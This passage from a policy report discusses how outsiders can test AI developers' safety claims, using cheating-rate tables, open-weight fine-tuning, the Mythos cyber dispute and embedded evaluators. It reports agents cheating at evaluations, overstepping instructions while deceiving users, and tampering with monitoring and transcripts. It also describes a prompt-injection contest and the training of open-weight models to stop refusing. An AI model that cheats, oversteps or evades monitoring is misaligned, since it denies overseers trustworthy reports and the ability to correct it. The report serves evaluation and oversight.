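The difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to come from one or two odd scenarios. If each scenario had the same number of runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25, because cheating in every run of 15 scenarios would give a rate of only 60%. Smaller differences are less reliable. One scenario accounts for 4 percentage points, so the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon could come from a single scenario in which one model always cheated and the other never did.

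Results like these can refute a developer's claim that its agents hardly ever cheat, but they can also give a claim some support. OpenAI reported that an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, never went beyond its authorised target in OpenAI's own test. The low rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in an outside test gives that report some support, though the two tests measure different things.

The percentages aren't rates for everyday use, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios. They also depend on how well the tester detects cheating. The US standards agency NIST likewise describes its own counts as what its current tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model. Some cheating does seem to be the norm. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports it in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

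The public interface is much less useful for claims about weapons, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer.

### Downloadable weights

Testers can train an open-weight model to stop refusing requests. Anyone with enough expertise and computing power can therefore challenge Reflection AI's "Limited" rating for Beam's biological risk by training Beam further on biology and repeating the virology test in the company's report. A much higher score would suggest that Reflection AI hadn't drawn out the model's full ability. If several capable groups did this and the score barely changed, the rating would be more credible than any company's own testing could make it.

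The same access let Reflection AI compare Beam with Kimi K3, another developer's model, without having to ask that developer for a version with no safeguards.

With a model's weights, researchers can also verify which model someone tested. Two laboratories can compare digital fingerprints of their files to confirm that they have identical copies, and they can repeat the test years later. Although open-weight models are the easiest to check for hazards, they are among the hardest to check for misuse because the developer can't see what people do with their copies.

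### Early access and the Mythos dispute

When a model is restricted, outsiders have to rely on the few organisations that the developer gives access to. The clearest case in 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who suspected the announcement was hype. People couldn't evaluate the model themselves, and it wasn't clear how much humans had helped to find the software flaws that Anthropic credited to it.

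The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did get to test Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. AISI had tracked such abilities since 2023, so it could compare the model with earlier ones on its own tests. The results confirmed that Mythos Preview was better at these tasks than earlier models, but not that it was as dangerous as Anthropic feared. As Quinn points out, the model attacked vulnerable networks, and AISI couldn't determine whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

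In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* tried to settle the argument using all the public evidence it could find. This review, by Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026), separates two skills that the public debate had often run together:

- Exploiting flaws, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. Here the jump was real and large. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend among earlier models, and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.
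- Finding flaws that nobody knew about. Here the practical gain was unclear.

The reason for the uncertainty about finding flaws is that Anthropic's programme for securing important software, Project Glasswing, greatly increased spending on the search as well as introducing a new model. The number of flaws found depends on both:

flaws found = money spent × flaws found per unit of money

If spending rises from €1 million to €4 million and the number of flaws found rises from 100 to 500, the number found per million euros rises only from 100 to 125. The new model may therefore be just 25% better. It may also be better than that, because the easiest flaws are found first and each further one costs more to find. To work out how much of the increase is due to the new model, outsiders would need the spending figures and, ideally, results from an older model searching the same software with the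 same budget.

Epoch AI also discusses the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its release didn't lead to a catastrophe. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because two models can match on some benchmarks and still differ greatly in their ability to write exploits, and a few weeks without a catastrophe are little evidence about rare events. The lack of a catastrophe does count against the most alarming predictions about what would happen as soon as such a model became widely available.

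The review shows that people without access to a model can still test a company's claim about it if others have published enough. Outsiders could confirm the claim about exploits because several measurements agreed. Checking the claim about finding flaws depended on records that Anthropic and its partners held. According to Pisonero Hernández, even the EU's cybersecurity agency was relying on an offer of access from Anthropic because the Commission couldn't yet demand it.

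### Internal data and embedded evaluators

Regulators and outsiders need a company's records to check claims about what happened inside it, such as how many incidents there were or whether staff ignored a warning. The outside investigation at OpenAI is the main example from 2026.

Internal records also help show how widely a reassuring finding applies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases of agents overstepping their instructions, 18 of them from METR's own capability evaluations. In 25 of the incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. METR found no case in which an agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its transcripts, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. The tampering that investigators found at OpenAI was easy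 to spot, so it may not count as effective, but it suggests that METR's conclusion might not hold for every model.

Both the AI Office and evaluators are interested in making such access more regular. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", in which qualified outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Some of the proposed questions concern the limits on the work at OpenAI: whether evaluators can widen the scope once they have started, on what grounds the company may redact their report, and whether the report should state that a redaction affects its conclusions. That work included only six days on site. An evaluator who stayed for months could watch a new model being tested instead of reconstructing the tests afterwards, but would also have more time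 to become friendly with the staff. The Commission therefore also suggests discussing rotation and cooling-off periods.

### The case that models are easier to check than platforms

A social media feed is different for every user and changes by the hour. Anyone who wants to know what TikTok shows to 14-year-olds in Poland needs volunteers, test accounts or data from TikTok, and the ranking system may have changed by the time they publish. The DSA's route to non-public data had produced nothing after ten months.

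Many people can run the same test on the same AI model right away. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models. They tried to mislead agents with instructions hidden in the material the agents read, and every model failed at least some of the time. These results would have publicly refuted any company's claim that its agent in the contest was immune, without a regulator having to request data.

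Testers also control what goes in. To learn whether a feed changes people's attitudes, researchers have to separate its effect from the choices that users made earlier. To learn whether a model behaves worse when a task is impossible, they can give it the same task in a possible and an impossible version and compare the results. This is a randomised experiment with no volunteers to recruit and nobody dropping out. It can also be very large. Distinguishing a cheating rate of 4% from one of 8%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about

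16 × 0.06 × 0.94 / 0.04² ≈ 560

independent runs of each model, which is a small job for a computer. Detecting a similarly small shift in voters' opinions takes thousands of people and several weeks.

Researchers can rerun past incidents involving AI models from their transcripts, as Anthropic did with its own, but they cannot rerun an election campaign with a different social media feed.

This argument is mostly right about the behaviour of a released model, but it covers only one part of a risk claim, the hazard. Repeating a test doesn't measure how many people misuse the model or what damage they do. Testing the hazard itself also presents four difficulties.

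Hosted models also change. A provider can replace a model, adjust its filters or rewrite its hidden instructions, and a tester who notices different behaviour may not know which of these happened. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-6.2 Astra during SecureBio's tests, so the first result on DNA screening was out of date almost immediately. This problem is easier to fix for models than for platforms, because an AI company can keep an old version available to evaluators, while TikTok couldn't bring back last year's users even if it kept last year's algorithm.

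Safeguards prevent the public from testing the claims that would justify keeping a model off the market, such as how much it could help with a pathogen. The public can measure whether a model cheats at programming, but testing for the gravest risks requires a version without safeguards, which developers have good reasons not to share widely. The number of people who can run the same test therefore falls from millions to perhaps a few dozen, all of whom need the company's permission or the Commission's authority.

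Outsiders have even less access to unreleased models. Companies use these models internally before selling them, and the worst incident of 2026 mostly involved one. Even the investigators OpenAI invited couldn't run that model. If the research exemption covers unreleased models, the AI Office may have no more access than those investigators did.

Finally, testers may have to withhold the evidence for their claims. A convincing demonstration that a model can find a serious flaw in widely used software also gives attackers instructions, at least until someone repairs the flaw. Developers can reduce this problem by publishing a digital fingerprint of the details immediately and the details themselves after the repair, which shows that they had the finding when they said they did. There is no equivalent repair for a method of making a pathogen more dangerous, so a company that says it found one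 in testing may never be able to show the evidence to anyone but a government.
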